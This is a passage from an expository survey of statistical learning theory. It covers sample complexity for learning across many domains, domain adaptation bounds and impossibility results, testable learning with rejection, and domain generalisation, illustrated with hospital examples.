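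Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, independently reached almost the same rate by reducing the number of rounds. If the errors in each round differ by at most B across domains, about B²/ε² rounds suffice. Within each round, Peng's learner plays a cruder game with the looser target √ε, to find a classifier whose error is at most OPT + √ε on every domain. A filter removes classifiers that do badly on any part of the mixture with at least half the weight. This makes it safe to treat very low errors as if they were only √ε below OPT, so B is about 2√ε. The inner game needs (d + k)/(√ε)⁴ = (d + k)/ε² examples, about as many as the round already used, while the number of rounds falls to about 1/ε, so the total is (d + k)/ε³. Using the improved method as the inner game lowers the exponent to 8/3, then 5/2, and so on towards 2. However, Zhang and colleagues point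 out that Peng's algorithm takes exponential computing time. Theirs needs only repeated ordinary training.

| Method | Examples needed | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training | dk/ε² | 50 million |
| Game with new data each round | (d + k)/ε⁴ | 15 billion |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | (d + k)/ε² + dk/ε | 2 million |
| Zhang and colleagues; Peng | (d + k)/ε² | 1.5 million |

The last improvement looks small in the running example but can be large elsewhere. With d = 10,000, k = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the extra term dk/ε is 100 million, while (d + k)/ε² is 1.1 million. Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao had already proved that no method can in general use fewer than (d + k)/ε² examples, apart from logarithms. In the running example, a single domain needs d/ε², or 1 million examples, and covering 50 domains needs only half as many again.

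These rates describe how the number of examples needed grows, but they omit constant factors that can be enormous. With the settings in Zhang and colleagues' proof, the algorithm would start by drawing about 10¹⁵ examples in the running example.

*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) combines the perfect and general cases in one formula, (d + k)(OPT + ε)/ε². This gives the earlier 15,000 when OPT = 0 and 30,000 when OPT = 1%, so a small unavoidable error only doubles the number. The paper also studies learners that choose which inputs to label from a plentiful unlabelled supply. When OPT is far below ε and the regions where good classifiers disagree are small, the number of labels grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But when OPT is larger than that, any method that returns a member of the class needs at least k × OPT/ε² labels, up to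 a constant. With OPT = 10% this is 50,000, roughly the number needed to measure a 10% error to within one percentage point on each of 50 domains.

The algorithms of Zhang and colleagues and of Peng return randomised classifiers. Zhang and colleagues prove that some problems need on the order of dk/ε² examples if the output must be a single member of the hypothesis class, so sharing reduces the number of examples by almost nothing. More computing power would not remove this requirement. Their proof uses a general loss between −1 and 1 instead of right-or-wrong error.

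### The price of checking noisy domains

In many real problems, no classifier is perfect, but the labels aren't arbitrary either. The hospitals may agree on what pneumonia looks like, while their annotators make mistakes. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet model this by assuming that one classifier in the class is best on every domain and that each label contradicts it with probability at most η < 1/2.

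For a single domain, this kind of noise does little harm. If η is fixed, learning still takes about d/ε examples, as it does with clean labels. The learner compares classifiers on the same examples, and wherever two classifiers agree, a wrong label counts equally against both. One might therefore expect k domains to cost (d + k)/ε. But Hanashiro and colleagues prove that, with 25% noise, the number of examples must be at least of order

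d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε).

The first term is the number of labels needed for learning, and the second is the number needed to certify that a classifier is nearly optimal on each domain. If annotators mislabel 25% of scans, a perfect rule appears wrong 25% of the time, and a rule one point worse appears wrong 26% of the time. Telling these apart by counting mistakes takes on the order of 1/ε² = 10,000 labels. With clean labels, the learner only has to distinguish 0% from 1%, which takes a few hundred. The other option is to learn the domain from scratch, using on the order of d/ε labels, and then compare the new classifier with the old one on the same examples. Hanashiro and colleagues prove that no third approach beats both by more than a constant factor.

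The proof hides a classifier's possible errors among many rare inputs. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, for example, a common input makes up 80% of a domain, and 100 rare inputs make up 0.2% each. The learner has to check a classifier that always answers 0, using labels with 25% noise. The classifier is either right everywhere and disagrees with 25% of the labels, or wrong on ten unknown rare inputs and disagrees with 26%. The learner rarely sees the same rare input often enough to know its true label. With k domains, the errors may be in any one of them, and each domain has its own inputs, so the learner has to check every domain using examples from that domain.

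Learning cannot take far fewer examples than checking, because any successful learner can be turned into a checker. The checker uses the learner to get a good classifier for each domain, then compares the candidate with it on about 1/ε more examples per domain. If learning took far fewer examples than checking, this checker would need fewer examples than the lower bound on checking allows.

In the running example, 1/ε² and d/ε are both 10,000, so the formula gives 10,000 + 50 × 10,000 = 510,000 examples. Learning each domain separately takes 500,000, so noise has removed the benefit of sharing. When a perfect classifier exists, 15,000 are enough. These numbers only illustrate the formula, since the proof requires both d and 1/ε to be at least 40 million. Sharing still helps with richer classes. With d = 10,000 and the same ε, the formula gives 1.5 million examples, while separate learning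 takes 50 million, because the domains can share examples for learning but not for certification.

Hanashiro and colleagues let the learner return a different classifier for each domain, but their lower bound also applies to a learner that must return a single one. A classifier that is good on every domain can be returned for all k of them, so a method that finds one also solves the easier task of finding a good classifier for each domain, and it needs at least as many examples as that task does. The choice of benchmark makes no difference here, because every domain in the hard cases has the same 25% noise and therefore the same best possible error.

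Whether a single classifier can always be found with this many examples is an open question. It can in the running example, where the learner can train on an equal mixture of the 50 domains until its excess error on the mixture is below ε/k = 0.0002. Since one classifier is best on every domain, no domain has negative excess error, so each domain's excess error is at most 50 times the average, and therefore below 0.01. This takes dk/ε = 500,000 examples, the same as separate learning. The question is open for richer classes, with d well above 1/ε, where this method needs many more examples than the lower bound.

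### Fixing a randomised classifier

A randomised classifier can label the same scan differently on different days, so a developer might want to pick one of the T classifiers and keep it. But the guarantee does not carry over to a single classifier. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) gives an example with k inputs, k domains and k classifiers. Domain i always produces input i, with the correct label 1. Classifier i is wrong on input i and right on all the others. Choosing a classifier at random for each case gives an expected error of 1/k on every domain, or 2% for 50 domains, whereas any single classifier is wrong on every case from one domain.

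In this example, a classifier that always answers 1 would be perfect, and a majority vote of the T classifiers would find it, although it is not one of the k. But Larsen and colleagues show that, unless BPP = NP, no fast method can combine the T classifiers into one good fixed classifier for every problem, even if that classifier may lie outside the class. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and BPP contains those a computer can solve quickly if it may toss coins and occasionally make mistakes. Most computer scientists expect the two to differ, though no one has proved it. If they do differ, any algorithm that returns a nearly optimal fixed classifier must take more than polynomial time, either to train or to label a case, as d, k and 1/ε grow together. This holds even if ordinary training is fast and the algorithm knows every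 domain exactly.

The proof starts from discrepancy minimisation, the problem of colouring items red or blue so that every set in a given list is split as evenly as possible. Charikar and colleagues had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists that allow a perfectly even split of every set from lists on which every colouring leaves some set badly unbalanced. Larsen and colleagues turn each item into an input and each set into two domains. Both domains draw inputs uniformly from the set, but one labels them all 1 and the other labels them all −1. A fixed classifier is then a colouring. Its errors on the two domains sum to 100%, and both are 50% only if it splits the set evenly. An algorithm that always found a nearly optimal fixed classifier could therefore be used to distinguish the two kinds of list.

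Three inputs form three sets of two. With only two labels, any fixed classifier gives the same label to at least two inputs, so it has an error of 100% on one of the six domains. A coin toss has an error of 50% on all six. It is easy to see here that no labeling splits every set evenly, but it is hard to determine whether one exists for thousands of overlapping sets.

The construction needs domains that label the same input differently. If the chance of each label given an input is the same in every domain, Larsen and colleagues can efficiently convert a randomised classifier into a fixed one. For each input, their method picks one of the T classifiers at random and always uses that classifier's answer. On each domain, the good and bad picks largely cancel out over many inputs, so the error stays close to its expected value on all k domains at once. A few very common inputs could upset this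 balance, so the method first draws about 1/ε² examples from each domain to find them. It gives each of these inputs its more likely label, which is the best answer in every domain because the label probabilities are the same. The conversion adds about k/ε² examples, which does not change the overall rate.

The same averaging can work even when the domains disagree, if no input is common. In the running example, suppose no single input makes up more than one case in 200,000 at any hospital. Then, with probability above 99%, freezing the answers at random keeps every hospital's error within half a percentage point of its expected value. Detailed medical images almost never repeat exactly, so the hardness result matters more for data with few distinct inputs, such as short forms with yes-or-no answers.

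Larsen and colleagues also note that the problem gets easier as OPT approaches zero. When OPT is zero, the majority vote already gives a fixed classifier quickly. They leave open whether a slow algorithm could find a good fixed classifier in general from only (d + k)/ε² examples. The same obstacle does not affect multicalibration, a related task that requires predicted probabilities to be right on average within many groups. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) obtains fixed predictors for this task at the optimal rate.

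### When the developer cannot choose the data freely

The low rates depend on the learner being able to choose where the next example comes from, but hospitals are more likely to agree to a few large requests than to thousands of small ones. If the developer must fix all the sample sizes in advance, the number of examples needed in the perfect case returns to dk/ε, or 500,000.

In *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025) worked out how much a few rounds of requests can reduce the number of examples needed. When a perfect classifier exists, a method with r rounds needs about dk^(c/r)/ε examples, where c is between 1 and 2. With three rounds, it needs (d√k + k)/ε, or about 76,000 in the running example. About log k rounds are enough for the full reduction, to 15,000.

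A numerical version of the lower-bound argument shows why the number of rounds matters. Suppose there are 100 domains. One needs 1,000 examples, ten need 100 each and the other 89 need only ten each, but the learner does not know which are which. With three rounds, it can draw ten examples from every domain, then 100 from each of the 11 that turn out to be harder, then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 3,100. With two rounds, it could draw 100 from every domain and then 1,000 from the hardest, for a total of 11,000, or draw ten from every domain and then 1,000 from each of the 11 harder ones, for a total of 12,000. With one round, it must draw 1,000 from every domain, or 100,000. A small sample from the hardest domain looks just like one from a moderately hard domain, so the learner can't identify the hardest domain early.

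When no classifier is perfect, the method of Zhang and colleagues can change its sample requests in any of about ln k/ε² rounds. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao reach the same sample size, (d + k)/ε², in about √k rounds. For 50 hospitals, this reduces 39,000 rounds to about seven, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also proved that the number of rounds needed to solve an abstract optimisation problem that captures most existing algorithms grows as a power of k, so a method that needed far fewer rounds would have to work in a fundamentally different way.

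Often the developer can't choose how much data each group gets, because the data already exist and one group is much smaller than the other. A simple response is undersampling, which discards examples from the larger group until the two are equal. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, prove that despite discarding data, undersampling is within a constant factor of the best any method can do in the worst case. They measure excess error on an equal mixture of the two groups, which is at least half the excess error on either group, provided that neither group's excess error is negative.

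In their main result, the groups are the two label classes and the input is a single number between 0 and 1. The distribution of inputs within each class changes gradually, but is otherwise unrestricted, so there is no hypothesis class with a finite d. If the smaller class has n_min training examples, then for any method there is a pair of distributions on which its expected excess error is at least

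(1/600) × n_min^(−1/3).

The bound does not depend on the size of the larger class. Even a learner that knew the larger class exactly would still have to judge whether the smaller class is more or less likely than the larger one to produce each input, and it can learn this only from examples of the smaller class. Halving the bound takes eight times as many of those examples. A simple method that divides the inputs into bins and takes a majority vote in each bin achieves the same rate on undersampled data.

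The larger group can be more useful when both groups follow the same labeling rule and differ only in their inputs, because its examples then also show how to label similar cases in the smaller group. But Chatterji and colleagues prove that the n_min^(−1/3) limit still applies when the two groups' inputs hardly overlap. The sharing in the earlier results depended on a hypothesis class of limited complexity, which lets a learner apply what it learns in one domain to inputs found only in another. Without such a restriction, the learner needs examples from the smaller group itself.

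This is a worst-case limit, and real data may have structure that a method can use. Chatterji and colleagues compare published worst-group accuracies for undersampling and for the best other method. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, undersampling discarded 97% of the training data and reached 85.6%, against 86.9% for the best other method. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, undersampling reached 68.9%, against 78.0%. The examples discarded from MultiNLI therefore contained information that helped the worst group.

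## One labelled domain and a different target

All the methods so far need at least a few labelled examples from every group or domain. Sometimes a developer has none from one of the domains. For example, a hospital might share thousands of old scans but have no radiologist free to label them. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from one domain, the source, and unlabelled inputs from another, the target, and tries to achieve low error on the target.

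### A bound with three terms

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, published the first version of the standard guarantee in 2006, and Ben-David et al. (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, developed it further. For every classifier h in a hypothesis class,

err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h) + D + λ,

where S is the source and T the target. The first term is the source error, which the developer can estimate from labelled examples. The divergence D compares how often two classifiers f and g from the class disagree in each domain, and takes the largest gap over all pairs:

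D = max_{f,g} |P_T(f ≠ g) − P_S(f ≠ g)|.

The last term is the lowest total error that a single classifier in the class achieves on the two domains:

λ = min_f [err_S(f) + err_T(f)].

To prove the bound, let f* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a target case, either f* is also wrong or the two disagree, so err_T(h) ≤ err_T(f*) + P_T(h ≠ f*). Replacing the target with the source in the last term changes it by at most D. On the source, h and f* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so P_S(h ≠ f*) ≤ err_S(h) + err_S(f*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

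Two rules of the form "flag the patient if the temperature exceeds t" disagree about patients whose temperatures lie between their cut-offs, so D is the largest difference, over all temperature intervals, between the two hospitals' shares of patients in that interval. If 30% of source patients and 42% of target patients are between 37.5 and 38.5 °C, and no other interval has a larger difference, D is 12 percentage points. With a source error of 3% and a λ of 2%, the target error is at most 17%.

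D ignores differences that no classifier in the class could act on, so it is never larger than the total variation distance between the inputs. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) explains that a finite sample can give a reliable estimate of D if the class has a finite VC dimension, but cannot give one of total variation for arbitrary distributions. To estimate D, the developer labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, then looks for the two classifiers whose region of disagreement best separates them. Richer classes can separate the inputs better, which raises D, and they also need larger samples. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the theorem adds a margin for sampling error of about 20 points with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each hospital, and about 7 points with a million from each.

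λ cannot be estimated from unlabelled data alone, however much is available. As the first section noted, two targets can have the same inputs even if one reverses every label and the other reverses none. If some classifier is perfect on the source, λ is 100% for the target with reversed labels and zero for the other.

This matters because λ can account for nearly all of the target error. By definition, the source and target errors of any classifier in the class sum to at least λ, so its target error is at least λ − err_S(h). If the source error is 3% and D is 2%, the target error lies between λ − 3 and λ + 5 percentage points. The developer can measure the source error and D, but these determine only the width of the range, not where it lies.

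### Why covariate shift does not help

Reversing the labels violates covariate shift, the assumption that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same in both domains, which many adaptation methods rely on. But Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that covariate shift and a small D do not together guarantee successful adaptation, and neither do covariate shift and a small λ. For each case, they construct two possible targets that require opposite answers but look the same to the learner.

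For an example with a small D, suppose the source hospital's thermometer shows only odd hundredths of a degree, from 37.01 to 38.99, and the target's shows only even ones, from 37.02 to 39.00. All 100 readings at each hospital are equally common. In any interval, the numbers of source and target readings differ by at most one, so D is at most 1%. Every source patient is healthy, and the target patients are either all healthy or all ill. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no reading occurs at both hospitals. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so it returns the same classifier, whose target errors in the two cases sum to 100%. The error is therefore at least 50% in one of them, however many samples the learner gets.

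If the target patients are all ill, λ is 99%, since the best single cut-off flags the patients at 39.00. A small λ would rule this case out, but it isn't enough without a small D. Suppose the rules flag patients older than t, all source patients are under 70 and healthy, and all target patients are over 70. If the target patients are healthy, a rule that never flags anyone is perfect at both hospitals. If they are all ill, a cut-off of 70 is perfect at both. In both cases λ is zero and covariate shift holds, but D is 100% and the source data contain no information about which case is true.

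In each example, one labelled patient from the target would settle the matter.

The two hospitals in these examples have no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the result still holds if the missing inputs are given a very small probability instead. They also point out that in realistic data the same input rarely appears in both samples, so almost any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. The thermometer example is absurd because doctors know that 37.01 and 37.02 mean the same thing, but that is an assumption about similar inputs, which covariate shift does not include. By the bound above, a small D and a small λ together are enough, and covariate shift then adds nothing. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* extends the argument from two possible targets to many. It measures how uncertain the target labels remain given all the data, and proves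 that this uncertainty sets a lower bound on any learner's error.

Reweighting, a common method under covariate shift, gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show that it can remove all the error or cause all of it. In one example, inputs are numbers from 0 to 100, and each rule predicts 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Source inputs are spread evenly, with label 0 between 85 and 95 and label 1 elsewhere. All target inputs lie above 95. Ordinary training gives a cut-off of 85, which misclassifies only 5% of the source but predicts 0 on the whole target. Reweighting keeps only the source examples above 95, which have label 1, so the resulting rule predicts 1 on the whole target.

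| True target label | λ | Target error, ordinary training | Target error, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 100% |

Both rows are consistent with covariate shift if the source and target inputs above 95 are interleaved, as with the thermometers, even though the second row seems to violate it.

### What stronger assumptions cost

Both examples of failure depend on target inputs that are rare or absent in the source. One can rule this out by assuming that every input is at least C times as common in the source as in the target. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, observes that under covariate shift with fixed labels, every classifier then satisfies

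err_T(h) ≤ err_S(h)/C.

With C = 1/2, a source error of 1% guarantees a target error of at most 2%, without any target data. The guarantee is useful only if the source error is close to zero. A source error of 25% gives a limit of 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Knowing that the target is easy is much less useful than knowing that the source is. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, assume covariate shift and C = 1/2, and also let the learner know that one of two rules, "always 1" or "always 0", is perfect on the target. To have an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the learner still needs source and target samples that together number at least

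√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X|),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For a form with 40 yes-or-no questions, and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 810,000. For 80 questions it is about 850 billion.

A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose half of all possible forms have label 1, in no particular pattern, and the source contains every form equally often. The target contains either only forms with label 1 or only forms with label 0. The learner can find out which only when a form appears in both samples, because its source label then gives the answer. Such matches become likely once the samples reach roughly the square root of the number of possible forms, as in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. The three-term bound doesn't help here, because each of the two rules is wrong on half the source, which makes λ 50%.

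If similar inputs usually have the same label, the learner no longer needs exact matches and can give each target case the label of the most similar source example. Ben-David's guarantee for this method has a term that shrinks as n^(−1/(k+1)), where n is the number of source examples and k is the number of measurements describing each input. With ten measurements, halving that term takes 2,048 times as many examples.

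Ben-David and Urner found settings in which most of the large samples can be unlabelled target inputs, while the number of source labels needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way. As Redko and colleagues describe it, the method divides the inputs into small boxes, discards the source examples in boxes that contain no target input, and trains on the rest. This works if a clear margin separates the two labels in the target and some other conditions hold.

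A learner that must choose its classifier from a fixed class may even need unlabelled inputs from the target. For example, suppose that patients with a low or a high temperature are ill and those with a normal one are healthy. A rule with a single cut-off can separate only one of the two ill groups from the healthy patients. If the source contains all three kinds of patient and the target contains only normal ones and one extreme, the learner needs to know which extreme it is. It can find this out from a few unlabelled target patients, but not from any amount of source data.

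### When matching the inputs does harm

The developer can measure the source error and D, so many methods try to minimise both by learning a representation in which the two domains look alike and the source classifier still works well. The bound then applies to classifiers that use this representation, but λ may be much larger for them than for classifiers that use the original inputs.

In the earlier example of two hospitals where 10% and 40% of patients are ill, matching the representations forces the two errors to sum to at least 30%. A classifier with no source error therefore has a target error of at least 30%. This is true even if a classifier using the original scans could have been perfect for both hospitals. In that case, matching has raised λ from zero to at least 30%.

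If the matching is looser and lets the shares of patients flagged at the two hospitals differ by up to a points, the errors must sum to at least 30 − a. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general version of this trade-off, in which better alignment of the features means a worse joint error when label frequencies differ. It concludes that methods which only match representations and minimise source error are fundamentally flawed in that situation.

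Equal label frequencies don't make matching safe. If half the patients are ill at each hospital, a representation could give ill source patients the same features as healthy target patients, and healthy source patients the same features as ill target patients. The source error and D would both be zero, and the target error would be 100%. A representation can also discard information that matters only in the target, such as a sign of a disease variant that the source hospital never sees. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) analyses this loss of information and describes the resulting error as unobservable.

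### Learners that may refuse

A learner could test whether the domains are similar instead of assuming that they are. It gets the usual labelled source sample and unlabelled target sample, and it rejects if the test fails and otherwise accepts and returns a classifier. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduced this approach. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) states the two conditions that the learner must meet with probability at least 1 − δ when labels may be noisy.

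- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier's target error is at most λ + opt_S + ε, where opt_S is the lowest source error in the class.
- Completeness: if the source and target have the same distribution of inputs, the learner accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could meet the soundness condition by always refusing.

Computing D exactly can be intractable even for simple classes, so efficient learners use an indirect test. They train a classifier h on the source. They take products of up to ℓ input features, multiply each by h's output (+1 or −1), and compare the averages in the two domains. If any average differs too much, they reject. The test works when every classifier in the class lies between two polynomials of degree ℓ that are close together on average over the source inputs. If the averages match, no classifier in the class can disagree with h much more often on the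 target than on the source. The proof needs assumptions about the source inputs, such as that they are Gaussian, but none about the target inputs.

The test can be very slow. For linear classifiers with m Gaussian features, the known method takes about m^(1/ε²) steps, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 10^130 steps.

The soundness condition also has a weakness. When the two domains are identical, λ is twice opt_S, so the condition allows an error of 3 × opt_S + ε. If the best classifier has an error of 10%, ordinary training would get close to 10%, but the learner may return a classifier with an error of 30%.

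### Removing a term from the bound

In November 2026, Stavropoulos showed that the opt_S term is unnecessary. His shift multiaccuracy error is

SMAE(h) = max_f [P_T(h ≠ f) − err_S(f)],

where f ranges over the class. If this is at most zero, h disagrees with each classifier f on the target no more often than f disagrees with the labels on the source. The definition involves no target labels, so a learner can work on making it small. Applying the condition to f*, the classifier that achieves λ, gives

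err_T(h) ≤ err_T(f*) + P_T(h ≠ f*) ≤ err_T(f*) + err_S(f*) + SMAE(h) = λ + SMAE(h).

A learner that accepts only when SMAE(h) is at most ε therefore guarantees a target error of at most λ + ε. To find such a classifier, the learner first calls an ordinary learning algorithm repeatedly to make the same quantity small on the source alone. It then uses the existing test to check that the shift has not raised this quantity much.

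The resulting classifier generally has to be randomised. Suppose every case in both domains has the same input, 70% of source labels are 1, and the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". Ordinary training produces "always 1", with a source error of 30%. For SMAE to be zero, the classifier has to output 1 exactly 70% of the time, to match the source labels.

| Share of target labels equal to 1 | λ | Target error, "always 1" | Target error, imitating classifier |
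|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 70% | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| 0% | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The error of "always 1" exceeds λ by 30 points in the last row, while the imitating classifier's error never does. But the imitating classifier has the higher error in the first two rows, including the middle one, where nothing has changed between the domains. The new guarantee protects against the worst target labelling, and a developer who expects little change could reasonably prefer the ordinary classifier. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE(h) equals the largest amount by which h's target error can exceed λ over all possible labellings of the target inputs, so no smaller margin would hold for all of them.

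Any efficient method for meeting the stronger condition also gives an efficient method for ordinary learning with noisy labels, so known hardness results for noisy-label learning apply here too. For linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs, they imply a running time of at least about m^(1/ε), or 10^13 steps in the example with 20 features. This bound applies to algorithms that use data only through approximate averages, including gradient descent and many other common methods. Meeting the condition can also require many more samples than ordinary learning on the same source inputs, because the number needed depends on how well the class can fit random labels.

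### What a refusal achieves

Letting the learner reject fixes only one of the two failures from 2010. In the age example, all target patients are over 70 and no source patients are, so a test of the inputs detects the difference and the learner rejects. In the thermometer example, every interval holds nearly the same share of patients at both hospitals, so a test based on intervals accepts. If all the target patients are ill, a classifier that flags nobody is wrong about all of them. The guarantee still holds because λ is 99%, but it is worthless, and the developer gets no warning.

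The learner can also refuse unnecessarily. Completeness requires it to accept only if the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so it may reject a target that merely has more patients over 70, even if its classifier is right about all of them. Some related methods refuse individual cases instead of the whole domain, which lets a hospital use the classifier for familiar patients and send the others to a doctor.

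After a refusal, the developer still has no classifier for the target and will probably need labels from it. Redko and colleagues describe a bound for training on a weighted mix of labelled source and target examples. If sampling error in D is negligible, the bound implies that source data stop being useful once there are about d/(D + λ)² labelled target examples. With d = 100, that is 10,000 examples when D + λ = 10% and 400 when D + λ = 50%.

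## Many training domains and a domain never seen

A developer without labels from the target domain may still have labels from many others, and it seems reasonable to hope that a classifier that works at 50 hospitals will work at a 51st. Domain generalisation, the task of predicting in such an unseen domain, is harder than domain adaptation because the learner usually sees no inputs from the new domain, even unlabelled ones.

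Without further assumptions, no number of training domains is enough to guarantee performance on an unseen domain. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) points out that if all the observed domains are identical and the new one is very different, the data contain no information about the new one. For example, data from fifty identical hospitals are no more help with a very different hospital than data from one large hospital.

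One way to get a guarantee for an unseen domain is to assume that it comes from the same random process as the training domains. Another is to let an adversary choose the unseen domain but guarantee only what the training domains can support.

### Domains drawn at random

Suppose the training hospitals are a random sample of all hospitals, and say that a classifier fails at a hospital if its error there exceeds the target τ. As in the first section, the goal is a classifier that fails at at most a fraction γ of all hospitals.

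If a classifier was chosen without looking at the data and fails at 5% of all hospitals, the chance that it works at every one of n sampled hospitals is 0.95^n, which is 60% for ten hospitals, 8% for 50 and 0.6% for 100. The evidence that a classifier fails at fewer than 5% of hospitals is therefore weak after success at ten hospitals and strong after success at 100.

A learner chooses its classifier after seeing the data, so it may pick one that succeeded by luck. The chance of this depends on how many different patterns of success and failure the hypothesis class can produce. Dwork, Hu and Shao measure this variety with the domain shattering dimension. A class shatters a set of domains if, for every way of splitting the set in two, some classifier in the class has an error below τ − α on every domain in the first part and above τ on every domain in the second. The dimension is the size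 of the largest set that the class shatters. Errors between τ − α and τ count as neither success nor failure.

For example, suppose each patient has a reading from 0 to 5, and each rule flags patients whose reading is at least some threshold t. At each of two hospitals, A and B, half the patients have a reading of 0, and 10% of those are ill. The other patients at hospital A are spread evenly over readings 1 to 5, and those with readings of 1, 3 or 5 are ill. At hospital B, the other patients are spread evenly over readings 2, 4 and 5, and those with readings of 2 or 5 are ill.

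| Cut-off t | Error, hospital A | Error, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 35% | 22% |
| 3 | 25% | 38% |
| 4 | 35% | 38% |

With τ = 30% and α = 4%, the four cut-offs produce all four combinations of success and failure, so the class shatters the two hospitals even though its VC dimension is only 1. A rule's success at A is no evidence that it succeeds at B.

The example follows a construction by Dwork, Hu and Shao in which the number of shattered domains grows as the margin shrinks. As the cut-off moves up the scale, each added domain must switch between success and failure about twice as often as the last, like the digits of a binary number, which leaves less room for each swing in the error. A margin of one percentage point allows four domains, and a margin of 0.1 points allows seven. Dwork, Hu and Shao also prove that a class with VC dimension d has a domain shattering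 dimension at most of order d log(1/α) at margin α, and some classes reach that order. So a class that can be learned from a finite number of examples in one domain can also be learned from a finite number of domains, provided that the target leaves some slack.

The dimension can also be much smaller than this limit. If no classifier's error differs by more than α between any two hospitals, the dimension is at most 1. If the hospitals fall into seven types, and each classifier's error varies by at most α among hospitals of the same type, the dimension is at most 7.

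### Minimax training and what it assumes

The learner of Dwork, Hu and Shao estimates every classifier's error on every sampled domain to within ε. It then returns the classifier whose largest estimated error is smallest. They call this min-max ERM, and assume that some classifier in the class has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε on every domain. The estimates can mislead the learner by at most 2ε, so the classifier it returns has an error below τ − α on every sampled domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of all domains on which that classifier fails is then at most of order

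(G log² n + log(1/δ))/n,

where G is the domain shattering dimension and n is the number of sampled domains. With G = 10 and γ = 5%, this means about 200 hospitals, ignoring constants and logarithms. A lower bound shows that learners need about this many in general, although its proof adds a few domains to the family and uses a slightly stricter target.

Ordinary training on the pooled data can fail here. Suppose one classifier has 30% error on every domain, and another has no error on half of the domains and 50% on the rest. Pooled training picks the second because its average error is lower, at 25%. But if the target is at most 30% error, the second classifier misses it on half of the domains, while the first meets it on all of them.

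The guarantee depends on there being one classifier that does well on every domain. It need not be the best on any of them, and the target can be as mild as 30%. But such a classifier may not exist if the domains conflict, as when hospitals label the same scans differently.

The developer can partly check this assumption. The proof uses it only to ensure that the learner finds a classifier with an error below τ − α on every sampled domain. If the learner finds one, the bound applies whether or not the assumption holds elsewhere. But the data can't confirm that the new hospital comes from the same random draw. Hospitals that share their scans may be larger and better equipped than others, and in that case "95% of hospitals" in the bound means 95% of hospitals like the ones that shared.

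### More domains or more data from each

Some researchers aim for a low average error over new domains instead of a low error on nearly all of them. Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, study this goal with n random domains and m examples from each. They assume covariate shift, so the rule linking inputs to labels is the same everywhere. For typical hypothesis classes, the excess error of ordinary pooled training shrinks in proportion to

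1/√(mn) + 1/√n.

With 25 domains and 10,000 examples from each, the first term is 0.002 and the second is 0.2. More examples from the same domains reduce only the first term, which is already negligible.

No other method can improve on this rate in the worst case, because each domain might contain only one input. Ten thousand examples from such a domain would be copies of a single example, so learning from n domains would be as hard as learning from n examples. This may explain why specialised methods have struggled to beat ERM on benchmarks. It is consistent with the advantage of minimax training in the 30% example, because the goal there was to meet a target on nearly every domain.

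Gouk and colleagues also identify assumptions under which fewer domains suffice. If every input that occurs in one domain occurs in all of them, at frequencies that differ by at most a fixed factor, and the class contains the true labelling rule, then enough data from a single domain is sufficient. A developer can also choose a class in which every classifier ignores some difference between domains, such as the orientation of a molecule. That choice must rest on knowledge from outside the training sample, because a developer who uses the training data to pick classifiers that seem to ignore the difference loses the guarantee.

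A low average can still hide failures. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, convert it into a statement about most domains with a standard inequality. On at least a share 1 − κ of domains, the error is at most

average error + √((1 − κ)/κ) × standard deviation of the error across domains.

If a classifier's error averages 5% across domains, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, its error is at most about 18% on 95% of domains. This bound uses the standard deviation over all domains, and Li and colleagues warn that reducing it on the training domains doesn't necessarily reduce it on new ones.

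### Domains chosen by an adversary

Most medical data comes from research hospitals, and a rural hospital is not a random draw from them. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu therefore make no assumption about how the new domain relates to the k training domains. They ask what conclusions the training data could support even if the learner knew all k domains exactly.

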